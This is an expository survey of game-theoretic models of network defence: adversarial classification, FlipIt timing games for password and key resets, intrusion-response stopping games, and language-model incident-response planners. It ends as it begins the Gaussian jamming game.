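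A decision error occurs when a player intends one action and carries out another. Suppose a defender wants to monitor in half the rounds, but its software fails to start the monitor one time in ten. If the defender knows this, it can try to monitor in 55.6 per cent of rounds and end up monitoring in 50 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues show that players who know their own error rates can compensate so that the long-run frequencies are the same as without errors. Compensation has a practical limit, since a defender with this software can never monitor more than 90 per cent of the time. If the players are unaware of the errors, play can still settle, but at a different equilibrium.

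Observation errors work in a similar way. Suppose a neighbour attacks in 10 per cent of rounds, and the defender's sensor detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives false alarms in 10 per cent of quiet rounds. The sensor then reports attacks in 18 per cent of rounds. If the defender knows both rates, it can calculate the true frequency as (0.18 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 10 per cent. If it believes the false alarm rate is only 5 per cent, it gets 15.3 per cent instead. In the numerical case from Liu and colleagues' game, monitoring is worthwhile when attacks occur in more than 10.5 per cent of rounds, so this mistake would lead the defender to monitor when it shouldn't.

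The correction fails altogether if the monitor reports attacks equally often whether or not there is one, because the calculation then divides by zero.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a continuous-time approximation of the learning process converges in games where each player has two actions. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee convergence when the players move in rounds. They also assume that errors are independent from one round to the next. That is reasonable for radio noise but not for an intruder who tampers with the logs, since the errors would then occur precisely when there is an attack.

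### When honest behaviour looks like an attack

In Liu and colleagues' game, a regular node never does anything that resembles an attack, so every false alarm comes from detector error. On many networks, innocent or annoying users do some of the same things as a serious intruder. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) models a defender who must decide whether an intruder is a spy or a spammer. The spy wants data from a file server and chooses how many times to hit it. The spammer mainly attacks the mail server and hits the file server at random, with known probabilities. The defender picks a threshold number of file server hits and classifies any intruder who reaches it as a spy.

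Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, generalise this to attacks with many observable features and let the defender use any classification rule. The attacker earns a reward that depends on the attack and keeps it even if the defender detects the attack, but detection reduces the attacker's payoff by *D* and raises the defender's by the same amount. A false alarm reduces the defender's payoff by *F*. They prove that the defender does no worse by considering only rules that put a threshold on the attacker's reward. With 20 possible attacks, that reduces the number of rules to consider from about a million to 21.

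Rank the possible rewards from lowest to highest as *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and let *P*(*r*ᵢ) be the probability that a non-attacker's behaviour corresponds to reward *r*ᵢ. In equilibrium both players randomise over the upper part of the range, with probabilities

threshold at *r*ᵢ: (*r*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ₋₁) / *D*

attack worth *r*ᵢ: ((1 − *μ*)/*μ*) × (*F*/*D*) × *P*(*r*ᵢ).

The remaining probability goes to the ends of the range. Both formulas follow from indifference. An attacker who moves up one step gains *r*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ₋₁, which must equal the expected loss from the higher chance of detection. A defender who raises the threshold one step has fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, and these two effects must cancel out. The attacker therefore copies the non-attacker's distribution, but only for the more rewarding attacks.

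In one of the 2012 paper's examples, there are seven time slots, and the spammer hits the file server in each with probability 0.1. One intruder in five is a spy. The spy gains 1 per hit and loses 15 if detected, and the defender loses 23 for a false alarm. The defender uses each threshold from two to seven hits with probability 1/15, and with the remaining probability of 0.6 it classifies the intruder as a spammer whatever it observes. Under the formula, the spy hits the file server twice 76 per cent of the time, three times 14 per cent and once 8 per cent. The defender catches only about 7 per cent of spies. It accepts this because spammers are four times as common and the penalty for misclassifying one as a spy is large.

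Dritsoula and colleagues show that the equilibrium mix guarantees the defender at least its equilibrium payoff against any attacker, even an irrational one, which was not true of the Alpcan-Başar game. The guarantee holds because the game, though not zero-sum, has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. The defender's payoff differs from the attacker's loss only by the false alarm cost, which the attacker's choice doesn't affect.

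The guarantee depends on the payoffs having this form. Dritsoula and colleagues consider the form reasonable for malware in an app store, where a malicious app has already made money by the time the store removes it. It doesn't suit a filter that blocks an attack before it does harm, or a tax audit in which the fine grows with the amount evaded.

They also tested whether a second sensor is worth buying. The defender's payoff rose when it began using a second feature that the attacker didn't know about, and fell when the attacker found out. Once both sides had adjusted to the new sensor, the defender was still better off than with one sensor, but most of the initial gain had disappeared. An organisation that evaluates a sensor on data collected before attackers have adapted to it is likely to overestimate its value.

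### What a type leaves out

The defender needs the list of types and their probabilities before play begins. An ad hoc network may have no central record from which to estimate them, and errors can substantially increase the defender's losses. In the numerical case, if a fifth of neighbours are malicious but the defender's prior is 0.05, it never monitors and loses 2 per round, compared with 1.05 with the correct prior. If 5 per cent are malicious but the prior is 0.2, it loses about 1.0 instead of 0.5.

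The defender can correct a poor prior by updating it, but only among the attacker types included in the model. A type with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Including more types also makes the model harder to solve. Dritsoula and colleagues note that with two or more types of strategic attacker, their model would no longer reduce to a simple matrix game.

The model also fixes each node's type, but in practice an intruder can take over an honest node. Suppose a neighbour behaves honestly for 20 rounds, while the light monitor raises four false alerts, and an intruder then captures it. The defender's belief that the neighbour is malicious has fallen so far that it takes about 20 more rounds of continuous attack, on average, to return to the threshold, and the heavy monitor stays off throughout. An attacker could also discard a bad reputation by rejoining the network under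 a new identity, if the defender gives every newcomer the same prior.

Even with the right types and the right prior, the defender can learn only from moves that leave a trace. Stealthy takeover, which the game FlipIt models, may leave none. If an attack sets off the light monitor only as often as ordinary traffic does, the observations don't change the odds, and the defender's belief stays at 0.05. The heavy monitor might detect nine in ten of these attacks, but the defender never has a reason to switch it on.

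## FlipIt: control of a computer when neither side can see who holds it

In 2011, intruders broke into the security company RSA, reportedly to steal military secrets or intellectual property from organisations that relied on its login tokens. Security specialists call this an advanced persistent threat, in which a well-funded group with a specific objective enters a system quietly, stays for a long time and may even steal the cryptographic keys that protect the rest of the system.

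Three researchers at RSA's laboratories and Ronald Rivest of MIT designed a game for this situation, *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013). They assume that the attacker will break in repeatedly, and ask how often the defender should take the system back.

In FlipIt, two players compete for control of a resource, such as a password, a key or a whole network. A player takes control by making a move, which carries a fee. Neither player can see the other's moves, and only by moving can a player find out whether the other had control. The defender might move by resetting a password or reinstalling a server, while the attacker moves by breaking in.

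Either player can move at any moment, and the game goes on indefinitely. A player's payoff is the fraction of time it controls the computer, minus its average spending on moves per unit of time. There is only one kind of move, so a strategy is a rule for when to make it.

### Moving at regular intervals

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval with a random starting time. Suppose the defender moves *a* times a month and the attacker *b* times, where *b* is no greater than *a*. Each gap between the defender's moves lasts 1/*a* months, and the attacker moves in a given gap with probability *b*/*a*. Its move is equally likely to come at any point in the gap, so it then keeps control for half the gap on average. The attacker therefore has control for a fraction *b*/(2*a*) of the time. If a move costs the defender *k*₀ and the attacker *k*₁, their payoffs are:

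defender: 1 − *b*/(2*a*) − *k*₀*a*

attacker: *b*/(2*a*) − *k*₁*b*

The unit of cost is one month of control, so a move cost of 0.1 equals the value of three days of control.

The attacker's payoff equals *b* × (1/(2*a*) − *k*₁). The attacker gains by moving more often if the bracket is positive and should stay out if it is negative, so the attacker is indifferent only when *a* = 1/(2*k*₁). The defender maximizes its payoff by choosing *a* so that the derivative, *b*/(2*a*²) − *k*₀, equals zero. Substituting the defender's equilibrium rate, *a* = 1/(2*k*₁), gives *b* = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²). This solution holds when *k*₀ is below *k*₁, and the payoffs are then 1 − *k*₀/*k*₁ for the defender and 0 for the attacker.

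With *k*₀ = 0.1 and *k*₁ = 0.2, the defender moves 2.5 times a month, or every 12 days, and the attacker 1.25 times, or every 24 days. The attacker has control a quarter of the time, but its break-ins use up everything it gains. The defender has control for the other three quarters, and its moves use up one quarter, which leaves it with a net payoff of 0.5.

The defender's rate depends only on the attacker's cost, as its alarm rate did in the alarm game. If the defender's own cost rises to 0.15, it still moves every 12 days, but the attacker now moves every 16 days and the defender's payoff falls to 0.25. If the attacker has the lower cost, the positions reverse and the defender's payoff is zero.

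A defender who can announce its rate in advance does better. At any rate above 2.5 a month, a break-in costs the attacker more than the control it wins, so the attacker stays out and the defender gets nearly 0.75. But this works only if the defender knows the attacker's cost. If a break-in actually costs 0.1, the attacker does best by moving about 3.5 times a month against a defender who moves 2.5 times, and the defender gets only about 0.1.

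Van Dijk and colleagues prove that a player does better moving at regular intervals than at random ones with the same average, as long as the opponent gets no feedback during the game. Suppose a defender resets a machine every 20 days. A break-in at a random time lasts 10 days on average. If the defender alternates between gaps of 10 and 30 days, the average rises to 12.5 days, because a break-in is three times as likely to fall in the long gap.

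### An attacker who learns when the defender last moved

An attacker with a stolen password can try to log in and discover that the owner has changed it. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore study an attacker that learns, each time it moves, exactly when the defender last moved. If the defender moves on a regular schedule, the attacker can soon predict every future move, break in just after each one, and have control almost all the time.

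In the numerical example, a defender who moves 2.5 times a month against this attacker has a payoff of −0.25. The defender can still deter the attacker by moving more than five times a month, because each break-in then gives the attacker less than 0.2 months of control. But that is twice the rate needed against an uninformed attacker, and the defender's payoff is just under 0.5.

The defender can instead draw each interval between moves from an exponential distribution. The chance of a move in the next hour is then the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing when the defender last moved doesn't help the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply is to move at regular intervals or not at all.

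In the example, the defender's best exponential schedule averages five moves a month. It keeps the attacker out and gives the defender a payoff of 0.5, which is no real improvement on fast regular play. Random timing helps more when deterrence is too expensive. If both sides have the same move cost, deterring the attacker with regular moves would use up the whole value of the resource. With exponential timing, the defender gets about 0.13 and the attacker about 0.54.

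Van Dijk and colleagues found in simulations that the defender does better still by waiting a fixed time after each move and then adding an exponentially distributed delay. When a move costs the attacker twice as much as the defender, this raises the defender's payoff from 0.5 to 0.72. In the example, the defender would wait about 7 days after each move and then another 3.5 days on average. The attacker would like to break in at the start of the 7 days, but it can find out whether they have begun only by breaking in, which incurs the cost of a move.

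That advantage disappears if the attacker can easily check whether it still has control, as it often can with a password. An attacker who broke in again only after a failed login would get more than ten days of control per break-in on average, and would need only six to break even. The purely exponential schedule would still deter this attacker, because each break-in would win only those six days on average.

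Van Dijk and colleagues left open which random schedule is best against an attacker who learns the time of the last move. *QFlip* (2019) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a player uses the results of its earlier moves to learn when to move next.

### Passwords, keys and virtual machines

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012), in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, used these results to advise system owners. Many organisations at the time made staff change passwords every 90 days. Bowers and colleagues call this a poor strategy because an attacker can learn the schedule. They recommend resets at random intervals instead.

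They illustrate the advice with a company e-mail account. A reset costs $17, mostly in staff time, and control of the account is worth $2 a day to either side. If a stolen password costs the attacker $20, the defender should reset at random intervals averaging 10 days, which keeps a rational attacker out. If the password costs $18, the best average interval is 66 days, and the attacker gains about $1 a day after costs. The defender's payoff is roughly 30 cents a day in either case.

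Bowers and colleagues stress that the figures are only illustrative. Resetting every 10 days would cost about $620 a year to protect an account worth $730. The model also assumes that each new password is as hard to steal as the last, which may not be true if people choose predictable passwords when they have to change them often.

The advice on cryptographic keys looks more practical because replacing a key is cheap. In another example, a firm has 10,000 keys that each cost $1 to replace. An attacker could steal all of them for $10,000 and would earn $4 a year from each, so the attacker needs three months of access to recover the cost. If the firm replaces the keys slightly more often than that, even an attacker who strikes just after each replacement loses money. These replacements cost the firm about $4 per key per year, while each stolen key would cost it $200 a year. If the attacker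 can't learn when the keys change, replacing them every six months is enough.

System owners can also lower the defender's cost by using virtual machines (simulated computers on shared hardware), which take minutes to restore from a clean copy, whereas a physical machine needs a full reinstallation. In the earlier example, halving the defender's cost to 0.05 would raise its equilibrium payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Owners can raise the attacker's cost by splitting a secret across several servers, so that an attacker has to break into all of them.

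### How people play

The equilibrium schedules are based on the assumption that both sides calculate well. In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) tested how people play, using 310 participants in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played one practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds against a computer. The computer moved at regular intervals, which varied by round from one to five seconds. Each move cancelled the gain from one second of control, and participants' pay depended on the difference between the two scores.

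The best reply is to move just after the computer every time. Perfect play would have earned almost 30 cents a round, and a tie earned 10 cents. Participants averaged about 11 cents a round, and the best single round paid 28 cents.

Participants who were told in advance that the computer opponent moved at regular intervals earned about 1.5 cents more per round than those who were told nothing about it. Another group was also told the length of the interval and the time of the first move, which is all that perfect play requires. This group earned no more on average than the first, although it improved the most from round to round. Older participants improved less than younger ones.

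The game's speed probably explains part of the shortfall. When moves are seconds apart, players need quick reactions and a good sense of time, while an administrator has weeks to decide when to reset a server.

*How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game* (Grossklags and Reitter, 2014) analysed this experiment further, along with a second one in which players had no visual history of the game. The two experiments had 456 participants. People who enjoy thinking problems through did better overall, but in the harder version without the history, they did better only once they were familiar with the task.

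In *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, Basak, Černý and colleagues (2018) asked whether a defender could exploit such differences between people. They had 155 people attack a network of six nodes over five rounds, while a computer defended the network either with an equilibrium strategy or at random. Groups of attackers with different personality scores behaved differently, but when Basak and colleagues fitted a simple model of imperfect rationality to each group, the resulting defences were not significantly better.

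Their game also differed from FlipIt in that players saw each other's moves after every round. In both this study and Nochenson and Grossklags', people played against a computer, so neither shows how a human attacker and a human defender would adapt to each other.

### Logs, thefts and networks

FlipIt gives the defender no information between moves. This assumption is reasonable for a stolen decryption key, which an eavesdropper can use without leaving a trace, but it is too strict for a firm that keeps logs. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps a player and advise defenders to monitor their systems. They also suggest a variant in which the defender discovers a theft with some probability, for example when the owner of a signing key notices a message they never signed. Other models give the defender a stream of noisy alerts.

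The payoffs also assume that every hour of control is worth the same. This assumption fits an attacker who uses a hijacked computer to send spam. But a thief who wants one database may need only an hour, and resetting the password afterwards doesn't recover the data. Van Dijk and colleagues intend the game for attackers who want lasting control, not for one-time missions.

Every move in the basic game succeeds completely. Van Dijk and colleagues propose a version in which some moves take more resources than others. In that version, installing a patch would remove an intruder who used a published flaw, but only a full reinstallation would remove one who used a flaw that nobody else knew about.

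Collins and colleagues identify two main approaches to modelling advanced persistent threats. One began with FlipIt, and the other follows an intrusion through its stages. FlipIt compresses those stages into one move, as do the games in Alpcan and Başar's textbook. It also treats everything the defender owns as a single resource.

Laszka and colleagues later extended the game to several resources in *FlipThem*. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) gives both sides strict budgets and lets the attacker observe everything the defender does. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) studies takeovers in a network of connected nodes.

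### Random inspections on an attack graph

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) combines FlipIt's random timing with a multi-stage intrusion. The model extends Cut-the-Rope, an earlier game in which an attacker advances along a path through a network and the defender tries to cut the path behind the attacker. The network is an attack graph, where each node is a weakness or a compromised part of the system and each link is an exploit that leads from one node to the next.

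The attacker is already inside, but the defender doesn't know where. The defender chooses a fixed number of nodes to protect and returns at random, exponentially distributed intervals. An attacker who enters a protected node gets caught. The attacker wins if it reaches its target before the defender returns.

Suppose the attacker takes two steps, on average, between the defender's visits. The next event is then an attacker's step with probability 2/3, so the attacker completes *n* steps before the next visit with probability (2/3)ⁿ. That is 44 per cent for two steps and 13 per cent for five. If the defender visited twice as often, these figures would fall to 25 and 3 per cent. The model fixes the rate of visits and includes no penalty for visits, so it can help a defender decide where to put sensors but not how often to inspect.

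Kouam and Rass calculated where best to place protection against an attacker who sees which nodes are protected, one who knows nothing, and one with uncertain beliefs that the defender can influence. They used attack graphs for two robots and for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application.

On the graph for one of the robots, the MiR100, the attacker's knowledge made no difference, because most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. Protecting the best five nodes cut the attacker's chance of success to 2.5 per cent. Guarding the shortest paths instead would have left it at about 17 per cent.

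Unguard has 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack, so the best nodes to guard depended on what the attacker knew. Guarding five well-chosen nodes cut the attacker's chance of success to 9 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent when the defender guarded the shortest paths. A database on two of the four lines was one valuable node to protect. These probabilities were calculated from assumed rates of movement, not measured in real intrusions.

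Kouam and Rass allow the defender only fixed placements, arguing that organisations find random ones hard to carry out. This restriction can help the attacker. In one of their examples, the attacker can reach the target by either of two short routes, each with a 0.8 chance of success if unguarded, or by a longer route with a 0.35 chance. The defender has one sensor. An attacker who sees it takes an unguarded short route and succeeds with probability 0.8. If the defender chose between the two short routes at random and the attacker knew only the odds, that probability would fall to 0.4. It would fall to zero if the defender could trick the attacker into taking the guarded route, but a careful attacker might suspect the trick.

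Kouam and Rass acknowledge that the sensors in their model never miss an intruder who enters a protected node. The defender also doesn't use detections to update its beliefs about where the attacker is.

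## Choosing when to respond to an intrusion: a stopping game tested on an emulated network

In FlipIt, the defender learns nothing between moves. *Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) instead uses a stochastic game in which both players choose their moves according to the current state of the network. The players are an administrator, who protects a web server, a file server and a workstation, and an attacker on the internet.

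A state records the software on each machine, whether the attacker has taken over an account or reached the data there, and how busy each link is. That allows about 4 billion states. Lye and Wing kept the 18 that matter in three attacks: defacing the website, flooding the network from inside and stealing data. They set the transition probabilities by intuition. For instance, an attacker who keeps attacking the web server's software breaks in half the time. They measured payoffs in minutes of recovery work, and a network manager estimated how long it takes to restart a crashed service. Recovery work can't undo data theft, so they gave it a very high payoff of 999.

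Lye and Wing computed one equilibrium and noted that there could be others. In this equilibrium, an attacker who has broken into the web server's software defaces the site with probability 0.33, installs a password-capturing program with probability 0.10, and otherwise does nothing. The program could lead the attacker to the valuable data, but the administrator might find it first. The administrator removes the stolen account and restarts the service with probability 0.67, and looks for a password-capturing program with probability 0.19. Lye and Wing take this as advice to repair the server at once instead of playing along with the intruder.

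The figure of 999 strongly influences these results. A network with a password program in place is worth 716 to the attacker, while one with a defaced website is worth 80.

In the model, the administrator has no moves when they can't see that the attacker has taken over an account. Real administrators can act on a suspicion, and the hard part is deciding how strong it should be before they act.

### The stopping game

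Hammar and Stadler modelled the choice of when to respond to an intrusion as a game. They published a first version in 2022 as *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* and extended it in their 2023 paper. The game is an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches uncertain events unfold and must choose when to act. A person selling a house faces such a problem, since waiting may bring a better offer but also costs money.

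In each 30-second step of the game, the attacker and defender decide at the same time whether to act or wait. The attacker can act twice, first to start an intrusion and then to end it. The defender can act seven times, in a fixed order from least to most disruptive. The defender first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, then drops traffic that triggers alerts, one priority level at a time. The seventh action closes the gateway to everyone, which ends the game.

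The defender sees only the number of alerts in each step, weighted by priority. The attacker sees the alerts, the true state and everything the defender has done. Hammar and Stadler chose this assumption so that the defender prepares for a better-informed opponent.

The game is zero-sum. With *l* actions left, the defender's payoff in each step is:

| | Intrusion under way | No intrusion |
|---|---|---|
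| Defender acts | 20/*l* | −2/*l* |
| Defender waits | −1 | 0 |

If the intruder leaves during the step, both players get 0. Otherwise, the defences end an ongoing intrusion with probability 1/(2*l*) per step, which rises from 1/14 at the start to 1/2 when only the gateway action is left.

With these numbers, the defender gains more from catching an intruder than from having no intrusion at all, and few organisations would say that describes their interests. But the attacker can prevent that gain by staying out or leaving early, so the defender's expected payoff in equilibrium is never above zero.

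### From an alert to a decision

The defender keeps a belief *b*, the probability that an intrusion is under way, updates it with each step's alerts, and carries it into the next step. In the single-round alarm game, the defender had one alert on which to base its decision.

Suppose that during an intrusion 30 per cent of steps produce a high-priority alert and 40 per cent produce no alert, while with ordinary traffic the figures are 5 and 85 per cent. These figures come from a later experiment by Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. Suppose also that the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way is 0.05, that an attacker outside the network breaks in with probability 0.1 per step, and that an attacker inside stays there.

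The defender first allows for a new break-in, which raises its belief to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. It then applies Bayes' rule to what it sees. After a high-priority alert, the belief becomes

(0.145 × 0.3) / (0.145 × 0.3 + 0.855 × 0.05) = 0.50,

and after a step with no alert it becomes 0.07.

Now compare acting with waiting over the current step alone. Acting pays (20*b* − 2(1 − *b*))/*l* on average and waiting pays −*b*, so acting is better when

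*b* > 2/(22 + *l*).

The threshold is 0.069 with all seven actions left and 0.087 with only the last one left. At a belief of 0.50, the defender should act in either case. After the quiet step, the belief is 0.074, so a defender with seven actions left should still revoke certificates, but one with only the gateway action left should wait. The full solution also takes later steps into account, because the defender can't reuse an action and the attacker will respond to it.

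The defender's belief that a break-in has happened depends on what it assumes about the attacker. If it assumes the probability of a break-in at each step is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same high-priority alert raises its belief only to 0.28.

### Why the best strategies are thresholds

The same pattern holds when the defender looks further ahead. Suppose the defender has one action left and the attacker follows a fixed routine. The expected payoff from acting is 22*b* − 2, a straight line when plotted against the belief *b*. Any particular plan for waiting also gives a straight line, because its expected payoff is an average of its payoffs with and without an intrusion, weighted by the belief. The defender can pick the best plan at each belief, so the payoff from waiting follows the highest of these lines, which together form a curve that only bends upwards. The line for acting can lie above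 such a curve on only one unbroken stretch. Acting is best when the defender is certain of an intrusion, so that stretch runs from some threshold up to 1.

Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender still has a best response of this form when it can take several actions, and that the threshold never falls as those actions are used up. The proof assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. In their measurements, nearly all of about 72 million comparisons met this condition, so it holds approximately.

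The attacker also has a best response with thresholds, as long as the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief rises. The attacker breaks in only while the probability that the defender will act is low enough, and leaves once that probability is high enough. This makes the game much easier to solve, because seven numbers describe a defender's strategy and fourteen describe an attacker's.

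### Learning by fictitious play

If the defender always used the same thresholds, an attacker who can work out the defender's belief would know when it was safe to continue. Both players therefore randomise in the solution, which Hammar and Stadler compute with a version of fictitious play.

Both players start with random thresholds. In each round, the algorithm finds each player's best response to the other's current strategy and adds it to that player's list. The player's new strategy is to draw at random from this list. For example, if the defender's list for some action contains thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, then at a belief of 0.5 the defender takes that action with probability 3/4.

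To find a best response, the algorithm shifts all of a player's thresholds at once, each slightly up or down at random. It simulates the game with those shifts and with the opposite ones, then moves the thresholds towards whichever did better. Each comparison takes two simulated estimates, however many thresholds there are.

After each round, the algorithm estimates how much the two players could gain in total by switching to their best responses. In an exact equilibrium that figure is zero. It fell close to zero within about 100 rounds, much sooner than with a general-purpose version of fictitious play that doesn't use thresholds.

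### Tests on an emulated network

A simulation of this game draws alert counts from a formula, while an emulation runs real software and counts the alerts it raises. Hammar and Stadler emulated a network of 31 devices, whose software included web servers, databases and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. About 20 new clients arrived in each step and used the services for four steps on average. During an intrusion, the attacker ran commands chosen at random from a list of scans, password-guessing attempts and known exploits.

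Hammar and Stadler recorded alerts over 23,000 steps, or about eight days of network time, and fitted one distribution to the alert counts from steps with an intrusion and another to the counts from steps without one. Most counts were below 1,000 either way, but much higher counts were more common during intrusions. A very high count is therefore strong evidence of an intrusion, but a low count doesn't rule one out.

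The researchers trained the strategies in simulation and tested them after each round of training in 500 simulated games and 5 emulated ones. They compared the learned defender with three others: one that acted on any alert, one that acted once Snort had dropped 100 packets, and an ideal one that knew in advance when the intrusion would begin.

Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (60 seconds) against the learned strategy and three steps (90 seconds) against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the defender who acted on any alert, but only because that defender had usually taken all seven actions, including closing the gateway, before an intrusion started. The learned strategy blocked the most attack traffic, but it also blocked slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule. As the attacker learned, both simple rules did worse, while the learned defender improved.

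The strategies performed almost as well in the emulation as in the simulation, where alerts depend only on whether an intrusion is under way. In the emulation, alerts can also depend on which commands the attacker runs, how busy the clients are and what the defender has already blocked. Leaving these factors out of the simulation evidently did little harm to the defender's performance on this network. Running more simulated games could not have shown this, because they would have left out the same factors.

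However, the measurements and the tests used the same artificial clients and list of attacks. The attacker chose only when to start and stop, not what to do once inside. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not try the strategies on a working network.

### When the defender's model is wrong

The guarantee of an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game covers any attacker that the model allows, but not mistakes in the model. In 2017, many organisations treated the NotPetya malware as ordinary ransomware when its purpose was destruction. Hammar, Li and colleagues cite the resulting delay as an example of a misspecified model. In his thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar acknowledges that four of his earlier papers assumed a perfect model of the infrastructure.

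Hammar, Li and colleagues give the defender a list of candidate models, which may not include the true one. After each step, the defender updates each candidate's probability using Bayes' rule, draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities, and plans a few steps ahead as if that model were true.

They prove that if the real system stays the same, the probabilities concentrate on the candidates that best fit the observations, but even the best fit can be poor. Suppose ordinary traffic triggers alerts in 15 per cent of steps, but the defender considers only 5 and 30 per cent. Over a long period without intrusions, updating by Bayes' rule makes the defender nearly certain that the rate is 30 per cent, twice the true one. If intrusions trigger alerts in 60 per cent of steps, each alert should multiply the odds of an intrusion by 4, but this defender multiplies them by 2.

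There is also a guarantee about performance, but it has a demanding condition. Planning ahead never makes the defender's starting strategy worse according to the model it is using. To limit how far the result is from the true optimum, Hammar, Li and colleagues must assume that this model correctly predicts the game over the steps the defender plans for. Even then, the limit is the starting strategy's estimated error multiplied by

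2*γ*ⁿ / (1 − *γ*),

where *n* is the number of steps and *γ* is the discount factor. With the stopping game's discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier falls below 1 only when the defender plans 528 steps ahead, and the computation grows exponentially with each extra step. In practice, the defender may do much better than this limit, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

The experiments used only simulation to test what happens when the true model is missing from the defender's candidates. The attacker's attempts always succeeded, but the highest success rate the defender considered was 80 per cent. The defender's belief settled on the best-fitting candidate, as the theorem predicts. In a separate test on an emulated network, the alert rates changed after 50 steps. The method adapted and was among the best at both blocking attack traffic and sparing clients, while each of two Snort settings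 did well at only one. But both sets of alert rates were among the defender's candidates from the start, and the attacker attacked at every step whatever the defender did.

*CyberWorld* (2026) separates a defender's errors in predicting how the system responds from errors in predicting how the attacker behaves. Over one step, the total error is at most the sum of the two. If they are 0.05 and 0.2, no predicted probability is wrong by more than 0.25. A more faithful emulation can reduce the first error, but it provides little information about how a real attacker will behave.

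A small error in a belief often doesn't matter, because it changes the decision only if it puts the belief on the wrong side of a threshold. *Gather or Act?* (2026) examines incidents in systems where computers control physical equipment. Moving the assumed start of an incident by 36 seconds changed the best action in at most 1.3 per cent of the ambiguous decisions that conclusive evidence hadn't already settled. Allowing the start time to be uncertain by three minutes either way changed it in 3 to 4 per cent.

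### Language models as planners

The stopping game gives the defender seven actions in a fixed order. A language model can read logs and propose a response that nobody listed beforehand, but the response may be useless. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, call an action hallucinated if it does not bring recovery closer. Their system generates three candidate actions, uses the same language model to predict the recovery after each, and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery.

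They prove that this removes useless actions if at least one candidate is useful and the model's predictions are accurate enough. The first condition is fairly easy to satisfy. If 30 per cent of proposals are useless and the failures are independent, all three candidates are useless less than 3 per cent of the time. The second condition is very strict. Suppose recovery takes at most ten steps, both in reality and in the model's predictions, and every useful action saves at least one step. The differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state must then add up to less than 1/220, out of a possible 2. The method can work with larger errors, but the proof does not cover them.

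Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu tested their method on logs from published incidents and report recovery times up to 22 per cent shorter than those of leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. The logs record past attacks, so the attacker in these tests could not adapt to the response.

In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) add a digital twin, a working copy of the affected network. A planner decides which machine to repair first, and a small language model proposes commands, which the system tests on the copy. In three attacks on a five-server network, the system recovered fully about 90 per cent of the time. Four much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so less than 75 per cent of the time with the same repair order.

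The planner's repair order depends on the language model's guess about the attack. Gao and colleagues generate ten guesses and keep the techniques that appear in more than half of them, which removes occasional mistakes but not ones the model makes consistently. In their tests, only 38 per cent of the model's reports of privilege escalation, where an intruder gains greater control of a machine, were correct. They acknowledge that nobody has yet studied what happens when a language model supplies the wrong model of the attack. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification* (Hammar and Li, 2025) uses Bayesian learning to handle wrong models in incident response, as in the earlier work on candidate models.

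### Thirty seconds at a time

In the stopping game, an intruder runs one command every 30 seconds, and the defender can respond just as often. A two-step intrusion therefore allows about two commands. An automated attacker that ran ten commands per step could run twenty in the same minute, but the defender's penalty would still be only 1 for each step it waited.

More commands would probably trigger more alerts, which would help the defender. But the measured alert distributions would no longer apply, and an attacker could choose commands that trigger few alerts. Shortening the steps to three seconds would restore one command per step only if the defender could also act that quickly. Gao and colleagues note that isolating a machine may take a few seconds, while forensic analysis can take hours.

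The defender also needs time to learn. In the experiments by Hammar, Li and colleagues, its method took about 7 minutes to converge with two candidate models of the attacker, and more than three hours with many more. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu warn that a delay of a few minutes can be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread. The recovery times that Gao and colleagues report leave out planning, running the language model and checking commands on the copy, so we can't tell from them whether the system could keep up with a fast intruder.

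## A jammer that listens: Başar's Gaussian channel game

In Başar's 1983 jamming game, both sides know that there is an attack and how powerful it can be, whereas the defender in an intrusion game has to work out whether an attack is under way. The players in the jamming game have to decide what signal to send and how to interpret what arrives.

Suppose a weather station sends temperature readings by radio. Each reading *u* follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and doesn't depend on earlier readings. The transmitter turns *u* into a signal *x* with an average power of at most *c*². The jammer hears *x* and adds a signal *v* with an average power of at most *k*². The receiver estimates *u* from the signal it receives.

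The payoff is the mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the estimate and the true reading. The transmitter and receiver act as one player that tries to minimize this error, while the jammer tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum. A receiver that ignored the received signal and always guessed the average temperature would have an error of 1.

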